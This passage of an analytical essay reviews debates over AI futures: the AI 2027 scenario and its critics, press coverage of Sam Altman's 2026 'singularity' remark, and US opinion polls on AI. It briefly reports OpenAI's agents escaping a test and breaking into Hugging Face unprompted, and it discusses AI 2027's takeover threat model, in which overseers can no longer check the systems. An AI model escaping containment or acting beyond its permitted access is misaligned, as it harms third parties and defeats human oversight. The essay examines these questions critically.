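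The slowdown ending also shows that people can lose control to other people. The committee comes to include ten to twenty executives and officials, and even the richest outsiders rank below the "tiny circle" who control the AIs. The committee's own control is also doubtful, because the human researchers can no longer check the systems that advise it. *AI 2027* states that this ending is not a recommendation. A commentator in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers only the race ending realistic and says the other relies on "wildly optimistic miracles".

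### AI as a normal technology

In the same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay in which they expect a much slower transformation. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

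Their main argument is that inventing a method is only the first step. Somebody then has to turn it into products, and organizations have to change how they work to use them. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, once they had rearranged their factories around many small motors. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program similarly has to test it, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

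These delays give people time to build controls, by which Narayanan and Kapoor mean ordinary measures such as audits, monitoring, limits on system access and automatic cut-offs. They expect supervising AI to make up a growing share of human work. In AI 2027, people either keep control or lose it within a few months, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor see control as daily work that engineers, managers and regulators can improve after something goes wrong.

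In its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project rejects six of its critics' claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress faces strict "speed limits". It also rejects the claim that people can control advanced AI safely without alignment, which means training it to have the aims they intend.

The argument about slow adoption is strong for hospitals and banks, but the plot of AI 2027 hardly depends on them. OpenBrain uses Agent-4 for its own research, so it doesn't have to persuade other organizations to change. Real AI companies have also been quick to use AI in their own work, as Anthropic's figures for Claude suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to the scenario therefore depends on their further claim that a company can't develop highly capable AI in a laboratory alone, because the systems would have to learn from real-world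 use.

### What the two groups agree on

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views. Yet they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) with three of the AI 2027 authors and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. It lists eleven points on which they all agree. It grew out of a workshop in July 2025 where members of both groups spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

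"AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" agree that AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply, and that the results will not be normal if this happens within the next decade. In November 2025, the writers on both sides all thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. None would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

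Much of the agreement is about policy. Both groups want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and governments that understand the technology. They oppose letting current AI systems control data centers, nuclear weapons or government decisions, and they say a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. In AI 2027, the public first hears of Agent-4 from a leak, weeks before the decisive vote. Rules requiring companies to report such systems earlier would give Congress and the public time to act.

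The two sides still disagree about what would follow once AI could do all AI research. AI 2027 predicts very rapid gains, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect shortages of real-world data and other obstacles to limit those gains. In a passage quoted in Asterisk, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. This makes their position easier to test than a general assurance that society always adapts.

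### Jedlička on missing conflict

Petr Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) that many forecasts of AI catastrophe leave out conflict. He mainly criticizes scenarios in which people lose control gradually. In one, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government until institutions no longer serve human interests. In another, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, harms such as manipulation, surveillance and lost jobs build on one another until society collapses.

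Jedlička objects that in these scenarios each harm makes the next one worse and hardly anyone fights back. He expects people who lose work or freedom to organize, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812. Others will depend on AI companies for their living or grow attached to AI companions, and may defend the technology. He imagines "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals" as opposing political camps. Countries may also take different paths, because their laws and institutions differ.

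His most original idea is the "social singularity". People who believe that superhuman machines are coming may react so strongly that they change how companies develop AI, or stop its development, before any such machine exists. A forecast can then prevent what it predicts, the reverse of Merton's bank, where depositors' fear causes the failure they expected.

The idea is too broad to test as it stands, because almost any outcome would fit it. Jedlička says that such an upheaval might stop AI, fail to stop it or strengthen the people already in power, and that nobody can predict when it will come. His best-known example also shows that people can revolt without gaining lasting influence, since he concedes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived.

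His criticism applies only partly to AI 2027, which he credits with showing conflict between the United States and China and development at different speeds. The story also includes protests, a leak and subpoenas, but it mostly lacks organized opposition with leverage of its own. Unions, for example, hardly appear, though they could strike without waiting for a committee to vote.

### Farrell on a future that explains the present

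Henry Farrell, who had compared language models to markets and bureaucracies, objects that such stories assume a definite future and interpret the present only in relation to it. In these stories, once strong AI arrives, either the machines master people or people master the machines, so present concerns matter only if they make one of these outcomes more likely. Farrell makes this argument in *Our Future Is Being Devoured By Feral Thought Experiments*, a 2026 essay in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, where he calls AI 2027 "a fine example of the genre".

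One possible reply is that AI 2027 was written forwards from 2025, without a particular ending in mind. That answers the charge about method, but Farrell's complaint still applies to AI 2027's choice of what to include. The scenario describes a whole presidential election, for instance, almost entirely in terms of AI, with little about voters' other concerns, such as schools or food prices.

Farrell goes further and says that people can't make even the limited, hedged predictions about AI that they make about well-understood phenomena. This is too strong, since forecasters have predicted some measures of AI progress fairly well over a year or two. He also says that these thought experiments crowd out other ideas and stunt democratic debate, but he doesn't measure either effect. He thinks worries about economic disruption may finally be changing the discussion. He proposes more stories as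 a remedy, and he agreed to judge a competition with a $5,000 prize for short fiction about a democratic future. AI 2027 had already asked for more scenarios, especially from people who disagree with it.

### Three rival pictures of the future

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, study such pictures as "sociotechnical imaginaries". The term comes from the scholar Sheila Jasanoff, who uses it for visions of a desirable future that a group shares and its institutions help to sustain. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare one text from each of three camps:

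- MIRI fears that superintelligent machines will wipe out humanity. It wants governments to halt or strictly regulate AI development, and to have an "off switch".
- Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, expects technology and free markets to solve every material problem. He treats regulators as obstacles.
- DAIR, a research institute founded by Timnit Gebru, wants technology to serve marginalized communities, which should be able to refuse harmful systems.

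Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each camp presents the path of technology as already fixed, which narrows the policies people consider. But their own descriptions of two of the texts suggest otherwise. They write that MIRI asks for an off switch, which it would have no reason to do if it thought nobody could use one, and that DAIR doesn't imagine AI as inevitable. Comparing three texts also can't show how any of them affected policy.

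They also cite a study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, which found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such promises reinforce themselves, because governments that have invested in AI need results. This fits Fisher and Severini's account of a race driven partly by belief in inevitability.

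Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, objects to describing AI systems as agents at all. He argues that their purposes come from outside, and that talk of a machine's decisions diverts attention from the organizations responsible for it. AI 2027 makes those organizations easy to overlook, since it says more and more about what Agent-4 wants and less about the executives who run it. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without OpenAI having asked them to. A company can be fully responsible for such an attack even if nobody there planned it, so calling the systems agents doesn't have to excuse their makers.

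### The authors' replies

*AI 2027* presents its scenario as one possible course of events. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland says that they wanted it to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. A specific forecast gives people more to examine than a vague one, but it is less likely to be true. For example, if a story has twenty steps, and each has a 90 percent chance of following from those before it, the whole story has about a 12 percent chance of coming true. The later events in the scenario also depend on AI speeding up research as its authors expect.

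The 2027 date was earlier than most of the scenario's authors expected. Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028, while Lifland's and co-author Thomas Larsen's were both 2031. By November 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2030, Lifland's to 2035 and Larsen's to 2033.

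*AI 2027* also says that it was written to provoke a conversation about how to steer towards a better future. In July 2026, its authors called for a deal between all the major powers to avoid a race to superintelligence. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they want the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown". Larsen said that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. The authors still expect companies to build superintelligence, but more slowly and in several countries at once.

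### How the forecast scored

Their last reply is that anyone can check the forecast. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on quantitative measures at roughly 65 percent of the pace in the scenario. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75 percent, but Lifland and Kokotajlo consider that figure a worse guide. They deserve credit for leading with the less flattering score, though they were grading their own work.

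In the scenario, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence runs from the start to the end of 2027, or about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by the score of 0.65 gives about 32 to 51 months, which matches the authors' range of late 2027 to mid-2029. They expect the takeoff to come later than that, because computing power for training and the number of human researchers will probably grow more slowly.

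Some measures scored much higher than others. A defender of the grading says in a comment on Second Thoughts that AI companies' revenue was running ahead of the scenario. The score for how much AI speeds up research was only 17 percent, partly because AI 2027 had started from too high an estimate. Its authors later conceded on the AI Futures Project's blog that AI was helping researchers about as much in late 2025 as they had thought it was early that year. AI 2027 was published before METR released a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

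Figures for revenue, computing power and test scores don't answer the social scientists' criticism, because they reveal little about who will make decisions. Even if every number in "AI 2027" had been right, its predictions about Congress could still have been wrong.

### Opposition in 2026

Some opposition of the kind that Jedlička found missing from the scenario has appeared. He mentions hunger strikes in 2025 and, in 2026, attempts to sabotage AI by poisoning the data that companies train it on. The Hollywood writers' union also went on strike in 2023 and won rules on how studios may use AI, though these don't limit what AI companies build. Jedlička says current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI.

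The AI 2027 team's campaign fits his idea of a social singularity better than the sabotage does. The team expects superhuman machines, so it is asking governments to change course before such machines exist. But his definition requires a reaction strong enough to redirect development, and a proposal for a treaty falls well short of that.

There is little sign so far that opposition has changed the course the scenario describes. Most of this opposition appeared after 2025, so it can't explain much of the slower pace in the authors' grading, which covers that year. The pauses AI companies announced in 2026 depart more clearly from the scenario, in which OpenBrain doesn't slow down until the committee votes in October 2027. However, the companies paused mainly after alarming behavior by their own agents, and they decided for themselves when to stop and resume. Nobody outside the industry has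 yet forced a change comparable to Europe's rejection of modified crops.

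## How the press has carried the Singularity story

The heads of AI companies can also decide when the Singularity becomes news. On July 25, 2026, the podcast *Relentless* released an interview in which Sam Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He announced no new system or research result, but reporters around the world linked his remark to OpenAI's disclosure four days earlier that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face.

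### One remark and several definitions

ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quoted nobody who disputed the claim. It quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, but he was talking about regulation in an interview from the month before. Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage* quoted no critic either, though it mentioned that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

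Other outlets looked for a second opinion. For *Fortune*'s *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) interviewed Brian Jackson of the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group. Jackson said a singularity would require an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself, whereas OpenAI's models were pursuing a task people had given them. In Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, said, "We aren't there yet." The longest lists of skeptics appeared in two round-ups, The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* and Shivam's *AI singularity explained* in India's *Business Standard*.

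| Report | What "singularity" means in it | Who disputes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| ABC News | AI can improve itself, and the progress may be hard to control | Nobody |
| Mint | AI overtakes human intelligence and improves too fast to predict or control easily | Nobody |
| Quiroz-Gutierrez | AI surpasses humans | Jackson |
| Al Jazeera | AI surpasses human intelligence and can enhance itself | Ó hÉigeartaigh |
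| The Week | People can't keep up with how fast AI improves itself | Gary Marcus, Nick Bostrom and others |
| Shivam | Good's, Vinge's and Kurzweil's versions, explained separately | Stuart Russell, Roman Yampolskiy, Bostrom and others |

Whether Altman was right depends largely on the definition. AI already helps to improve AI, so he has a case under the first half of ABC's definition, but not under Good's. The Jerusalem Post's *Sam Altman claims AI singularity reached, Technion expert says it is possible* gave the loosest definition. It described the singularity as the moment when AI becomes better than people at generating results, a standard that pocket calculators met in arithmetic decades ago.

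Several of the definitions also include loss of control, so the break-in looks like proof. James Barrat, who has written books warning about AI, was the only expert in Shivam's article to agree with Altman, and he gave the break-in as his reason. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been met, because Altman had recently said AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

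Even careful reporters confused the different versions of the Singularity. Quiroz-Gutierrez says Kurzweil expects an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict progress, and contrasts this with Altman's gradual change. That break is closer to Vinge's wall, whereas Kurzweil's smooth curve is much like the gradual change Altman describes. Reporters also disagreed about Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia. Shivam lists him among the leaders invoking the singularity because of a remark about human-level AI, while The Week lists him among the skeptics because he had called talk of a singularity "made up".

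Much of the coverage came from a few original reports. Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI*, a Romanian article, credits Business Insider for its account, and Mint's story has most of the same details, including the example of *The Terminator*. Shivam and The Week also took their Bostrom quotations from Business Insider. Someone who read four articles might therefore have seen reporting from only one or two newsrooms.

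The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* quotes Altman as saying that this was a decisive period in which "the curve can go one way or another". He thought people had to choose between AI authoritarianism and liberty. ABC News, Al Jazeera and *Fortune* left this out, so their readers learned of his claim that the singularity had arrived but not of the choice he said was still open. His framing also suited OpenAI, since it put rivals who wanted tighter control of AI on the side of authoritarianism.

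People had accused Altman of hype before. In March 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers saw company leaders' claims about superhuman AI as marketing. That June Altman published an essay, "The Gentle Singularity", which said that "the takeoff has started" but described only a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. According to Fortune (2025), some readers called the essay shameless hype. International Business Times UK's *What Is the Singularity* reports that after the podcast, critics on the social network X accused him of selling superintelligence and fear at once. A company about to sell shares has an obvious interest in seeming historically important, but nobody has shown that the remark raised the company's value, and the break-in was not good publicity.

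### The cover of Time, 2011

*Time* put the Singularity on the cover of its February 21, 2011, issue with the headline "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". A footnote in smaller type added the condition that the reader believe humans and machines would become one. Lev Grossman, the journalist and novelist who wrote the article, built it around Kurzweil. He had attended the Singularity Summit, a conference held by the group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

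The timing was also good because IBM's computer Watson beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* that month, and a documentary about Kurzweil, *Transcendent Man*, was reaching a wider audience. Grossman treated the idea as a serious hypothesis, but he also reported the doubts of the biologist Dennis Bray, who thought living cells were far more complicated than electronic circuits. The cover was free publicity for Kurzweil's film and books, and for Singularity University, a kind of business school he had co-founded. Google hired him at the end of 2012, but there is no evidence that the cover contributed to this.

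### The warnings of 2014

The next peak in coverage began in the spring of 2014 with the film *Transcendence*. As it opened in cinemas, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote an article with Russell urging people not to dismiss superintelligent machines as science fiction. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that summer. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in October he compared building AI to summoning a demon.

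In December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", and the warning became a headline. He was being interviewed about his new speech system and had been asked about its software, which learned to predict his next word.

Bostrom's book became a bestseller, and organizations working on AI risk gained money and members. Musk gave $10 million to one of them, the Future of Life Institute, in January 2015. At the end of that year he helped found OpenAI, whose founders said they wanted to make advanced AI safe and share its benefits. Publicity about the danger helped launch one of the companies now building the technology, which is roughly what one would expect from Fisher and Severini's account of the race. The founders need not have been cynical, since they gave the danger as their reason for starting the company.

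### The open letters of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. About a week later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Musk signed it the same month he registered a new AI company. The letter eventually collected more than 30,000 signatures, but no laboratory paused in response.

In May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely.

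Both organizations gained influence, and later that year the British government held an international summit on AI safety. The companies also benefited, because their leaders could appear as the responsible people to consult about a technology too powerful for anyone else to understand. That may not have been the aim, since Hinton had left his job and many of the academics who signed had no product to sell.

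### What researchers found when they counted articles

The longest record is *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016). Fast and Horvitz collected more than three million *New York Times* articles from January 1986 to May 2016 and picked out over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was, and marked which hopes and fears from a list it expressed.

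Articles about AI, as a share of everything the newspaper published, fell to their lowest level in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout, but the fear of losing control became more than three times as common among AI articles as it had been in the 1980s. This increase is based on only 231 mentions in thirty years, and a mention counted if even one worker marked it. Fast and Horvitz checked that rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, and found that about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express it. But they also found a similar rise on the discussion site Reddit between 2010 and 2015, so the increase is less likely to be a quirk of one newspaper.

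For *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen, Nielsen and their colleagues studied eight months of reporting in six mainstream British outlets in 2018. According to a summary in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, nearly 60 percent of the articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the individual sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Brennen and Nielsen concluded that this coverage presented AI mainly as a private commercial matter and undercut the role of public action. They based that conclusion on their reading of the articles rather than on a count, and it concerns AI in general, since few of the articles would have been about a Singularity.

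*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2025), a more recent analysis by Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, covers the six months before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They examined more than 49,000 sentences from 5,846 articles on widely read English-language news sites. After the release, attention to AI rose tenfold, and the articles focused more on experts and political leaders and linked AI more often with danger. The data end in mid-2023, so they cover the two open letters but not the "singularity" headlines of 2026.

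### Company sources, dates and novels

Of the proposed explanations for this coverage, the press's dependence on companies has the most evidence behind it. Companies control access to their systems and executives, and a product launch gives editors a reason to run a story that day. But in the coverage of July 2026, most of the experts quoted against Altman were academics, from Berkeley, Cambridge, Louisville, Toronto and Sydney. A count of sources would make those articles look independent, even though an executive had chosen the subject and the timing. Brennen and Nielsen's first measure, what prompted the article, is therefore more revealing than their second.

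Dated forecasts also seem to attract journalists. *Time* put 2045 on its cover, *Fortune* and *Business Standard* repeated Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045 in July 2026, and at least four outlets recalled Altman's prediction that AI would surpass people by 2030. A date gives journalists something definite to put in a headline and an anniversary to write about later. But these are examples, and nobody seems to have tested whether a forecast with a date gets more coverage than the same forecast without one.

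Founders who treat novels as plans give the press another ready-made story. Musk named two of SpaceX's landing ships after spaceships in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, and in 2018 he called himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". His company Neuralink works on something like the novels' "neural lace", which connects brains to computers. Amodei discussed Banks's *The Player of Games* in his 2024 essay on the good that AI could do.

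In the Culture, vastly superior machines called Minds run nearly everything, while people live long, pleasant lives and have little to decide. A founder who cites it as a goal is accepting a loss of control and trusting the machines to be kind. Founders less often mention that the Culture also has no money or companies.

The effect of these books on the news is not well documented, although there is good evidence that founders read and quote them. In the reports on Altman, it was journalists who brought in fiction, and they chose disaster stories such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. Fast and Horvitz's figures don't establish the effect either. AI articles were most closely associated with the keyword "science fiction" in the early 1990s, when there were few such articles, although discussion of AI in fiction has grown over the whole period.

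### Vinsel and the critics

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, thinks critics do some of technology companies' advertising for them. In a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, he coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Such critics accept companies' claims about what a technology can do, but call it terrible instead of wonderful. He wrote that it is as if they took start-ups' press releases and covered them "with hellscapes". He thinks critics have an incentive to do this, because it is easier to publish a book or win a research grant about a technology's dangers if the technology seems powerful.

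Horvitz co-chaired a 2009 meeting of AI scientists in Asilomar, California. Thorstad's paper opens with these scientists' complaint about the attention paid to radical outcomes. The *New York Times* covered the meeting on its front page, in a story about scientists who were "alarmed" and debating limits on research that might lead to loss of human control. The steep rise in the newspaper's AI coverage followed within months.

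In 2014, Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* dismissed the Singularity as science fiction's "faith-based initiative". This annoyed the futurist George Dvorsky enough that he held a public debate, published as the article *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?* (Dvorsky and Naam). Believers have also invited critics to their own events. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) recalls being the "token skeptic" at the 2008 Singularity Summit, where he debated Kurzweil before an audience of hundreds.

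These cases show that criticism can generate more coverage, but not that it leaves more people believing the claim. Silence also has drawbacks, since more reports would have looked like ABC's if Ó hÉigeartaigh and Jackson had refused to comment in July 2026. Critics who follow Vinsel's advice also need to know which claims are exaggerated, and Brown and Duguid misjudged this for language software.

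His argument is most useful as a rule about wording. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, told his readers that people can "perfectly well shut this stuff off" and that greed is the main reason they don't. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, of the University of Sydney, called the Hugging Face break-in a failure of security governance at OpenAI. All three criticized OpenAI without repeating its account of what its machines are.

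### Whether coverage grew because the systems improved

The simplest reply to these explanations is that AI got better and journalists noticed. Shivam's article lists some of the evidence. METR's time horizon for AI agents rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to about twelve hours in early 2026. In July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open for decades.

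The reply fits the last few years better than the earlier peaks. A quiz-playing computer did not bring immortality any closer, and no system in 2014 could have threatened humanity. Fast and Horvitz say the cause of the rise after 2009 is unclear. Neural networks were beginning to improve speech recognition around then, but their best-known success, in image recognition, came in 2012.

The attention ChatGPT received is hard for both sides to explain. OpenAI had been selling developers access to closely related models for months, so the tenfold jump in attention doesn't match a tenfold jump in ability. OpenAI didn't promote the chatbot heavily either, since it released it as a "research preview". The difference was that anyone could try it for free.

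A researcher could start to separate the explanations by recording each week how many articles mention AI, how well the best available systems score on fixed tests, and how many announcements companies make. Companies usually make announcements when their systems improve, so the last two rise together, and the useful weeks are those when only one of them changes. A film, a book or a podcast interview brings publicity without any new ability. Some companies also keep a better system secret for months, and if coverage rises only when they disclose it, ability alone can't be the cause.

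Comparing countries would help too, because most have access to the same AI systems. If British newspapers write twice as much about the Singularity as French ones, the systems can't explain the difference. Researchers would also need to count articles about the Singularity separately from articles about AI, since better systems might explain why there is more AI news but not why so much of it uses Vinge's word.

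July 2026 allows an unusually clean comparison between the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a new result that mathematicians could check, and Altman's podcast remark about the end of the human era. If AI ability drives press coverage, the counterexample should have received more. However, editors may have found the remark easier to explain than the algebra.

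## What surveys and experiments show about public belief

Nearly two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too fast, and the singularity headlines of July 2026 don't seem to have changed that. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives figures for February, and AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) gives figures for late September. In between, YouGov (2026) ran a poll at the end of May, and YouGov (2026) began another on the day Altman's interview came out.

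| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Feb. 17–23 | 5,119 | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | May 29–June 1 | 1,604 | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| YouGov | July 25–27 | 1,559 | 63% | 24% | 2% |
| AP-NORC | Sept. 24–28 | 2,140 | 64% | 27% | 8% |

In Pew's survey, 16 percent of respondents said they weren't sure. Nearly everyone in AP-NORC's survey chose one of the three answers, which may be why more people said "too slow" there than in Pew's.

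Feelings about AI have still become more negative. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had cooled, especially among young adults. But people can be angry about jobs or data centers without believing any part of the Singularity hypothesis.

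### Whether people expect superhuman machines

Between March 31 and April 2, 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how capable AI was at 22 tasks "compared to people who do these things professionally", and how capable it would be a decade later. Each person rated 15 of the tasks, chosen at random. The table shows the share who thought AI was, or would be, somewhat or much better than the professionals.

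| Task | Now | In a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 13% |

The largest rise for any task was nine points, for medical diagnosis. People who expected an intelligence explosion, or even Kurzweil's steady exponential growth, would not give these answers.

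Six months earlier, a different pollster had got a very different result. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. After reading a description of superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", 67 percent said they expected someone to develop it. According to Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 49 percent expected it within five years.

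About half of one sample expected machines to surpass the best human scientists by 2030, while little more than a quarter of the other expected them to surpass ordinary professional scientists by 2036. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in six months. The description probably caused the difference, because it also stated that Meta and OpenAI intended to build superhuman AI and that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Many people probably have no settled view of superhuman machines and form one from what the pollster tells them.

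In YouGov's poll at the end of May, only 22 percent of Americans agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, while 50 percent disagreed. YouGov adapted the statement from Yudkowsky without naming him. Fear of losing control of AI is more common. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on September 16–18, found that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, though even more worried about people using the models to harm others.

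About eight in ten AP-NORC respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This measures what people want, and even someone who thinks a machine could never escape human control might well give the same answer.

### How wording changes the answer

In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults from October 7 to 16, 2025, and asked how much they agreed with each of two statements that make nearly the same claim.

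| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| "Given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible to not create artificial intelligence" | 35.6% | 33.8% |
| "Humanity has a moral obligation to take advantage of artificial intelligence" | 26.7% | 43.8% |

The same people rated both statements on the same seven-point scale. Slightly more agreed than disagreed with the statement that mentions benefits, but disagreement exceeded agreement by 17 percentage points on the one about moral obligation. One statement is about using AI and the other about creating it, but someone who supports both could accept either statement. A campaigner could quote whichever result helped their case. A gap of a few points between two polls with different wording is therefore poor evidence that anyone changed their mind.

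### The poll published with the Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 letter asking for a pause, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists five Nobel laureates and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the signatories.

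The institute released Bryson Gillette's poll at the same time. Neither the pollster's report nor the institute's summary says who paid for it. The institute announced the results to support its own campaign, so it is sensible to treat the poll as a campaigner's poll, whoever paid for it.

Sixty-four percent of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions. That total combines 30 percent who thought nobody should ever develop it with 34 percent who would allow it once someone had confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. Another 16 percent were content for companies to develop it, either through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

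The institute's president, Max Tegmark, made a stronger claim, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" (Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). He appears to have counted everyone as an opponent of a race except the 5 percent who wanted development as quickly as possible. The opponents would then include the 11 percent who were happy with normal business processes and everyone who was undecided.

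Support for a ban also depends on the alternatives. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026) reported a poll of 1,007 likely voters who had to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred mandatory safeguards for the most advanced systems to either no regulation or a ban. The group campaigns for such safeguards, but CBS News similarly found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely and most wanted to slow it down.

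Most of CBS's respondents also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, which is close to Vinge's argument from competition. Someone who holds both views needs either a large American lead or an agreement with China. Gallup has found that a majority supports countries cooperating on AI development, so an agreement may be more popular than politicians assume.

Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who spoke to a reporter about the AP-NORC poll, objected to the argument from competition, "Well, they're doing it, so we have to do it" (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)).

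### Whether people think anyone can steer AI

Bryson Gillette's survey comes closest to measuring belief in the inevitability claim. In it, 67 percent expected superhuman AI, 23 percent expected something to prevent it, and the rest weren't sure. For expert-level AI, 75 percent expected it and 15 percent expected something to prevent it.

But people can expect something to happen without believing that nobody could stop it. A voter may expect her party to lose and still think it could have won with a better candidate. The 23 percent also includes people who expected the technology to fall short, which has nothing to do with human choice. And some of the 67 percent expected companies to develop the machines with proper safeguards, which would mean people had steered AI successfully.

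The survey gives some evidence that expecting superhuman AI does not make people give up. The pollster scored respondents on their knowledge of what AI can already do. Among those with high scores, 77 percent expected superhuman AI and 72 percent thought nobody should develop it, at least until it was safe. Among those with low scores, the figures were 54 and 49 percent. The group more likely to expect superhuman AI was thus also more likely to oppose building it under current conditions. This is only a correlation, and opposing something in a survey takes no effort.

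People have less confidence in those who would steer AI. Bryson Gillette's respondents most often wanted international scientific organizations to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, followed by national regulators, with technology companies fourth. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that in Pew's February survey, 67 percent distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59 percent distrusted companies. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 39 percent said neither could be trusted to do a good job.

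Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the same reporter that he expected self-driving trucks to run up and down the interstate all day and night. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. He may be right that one truck driver can't control AI. His remark would be an example of the discouragement effect only if the story had also persuaded him that a union or a government couldn't.

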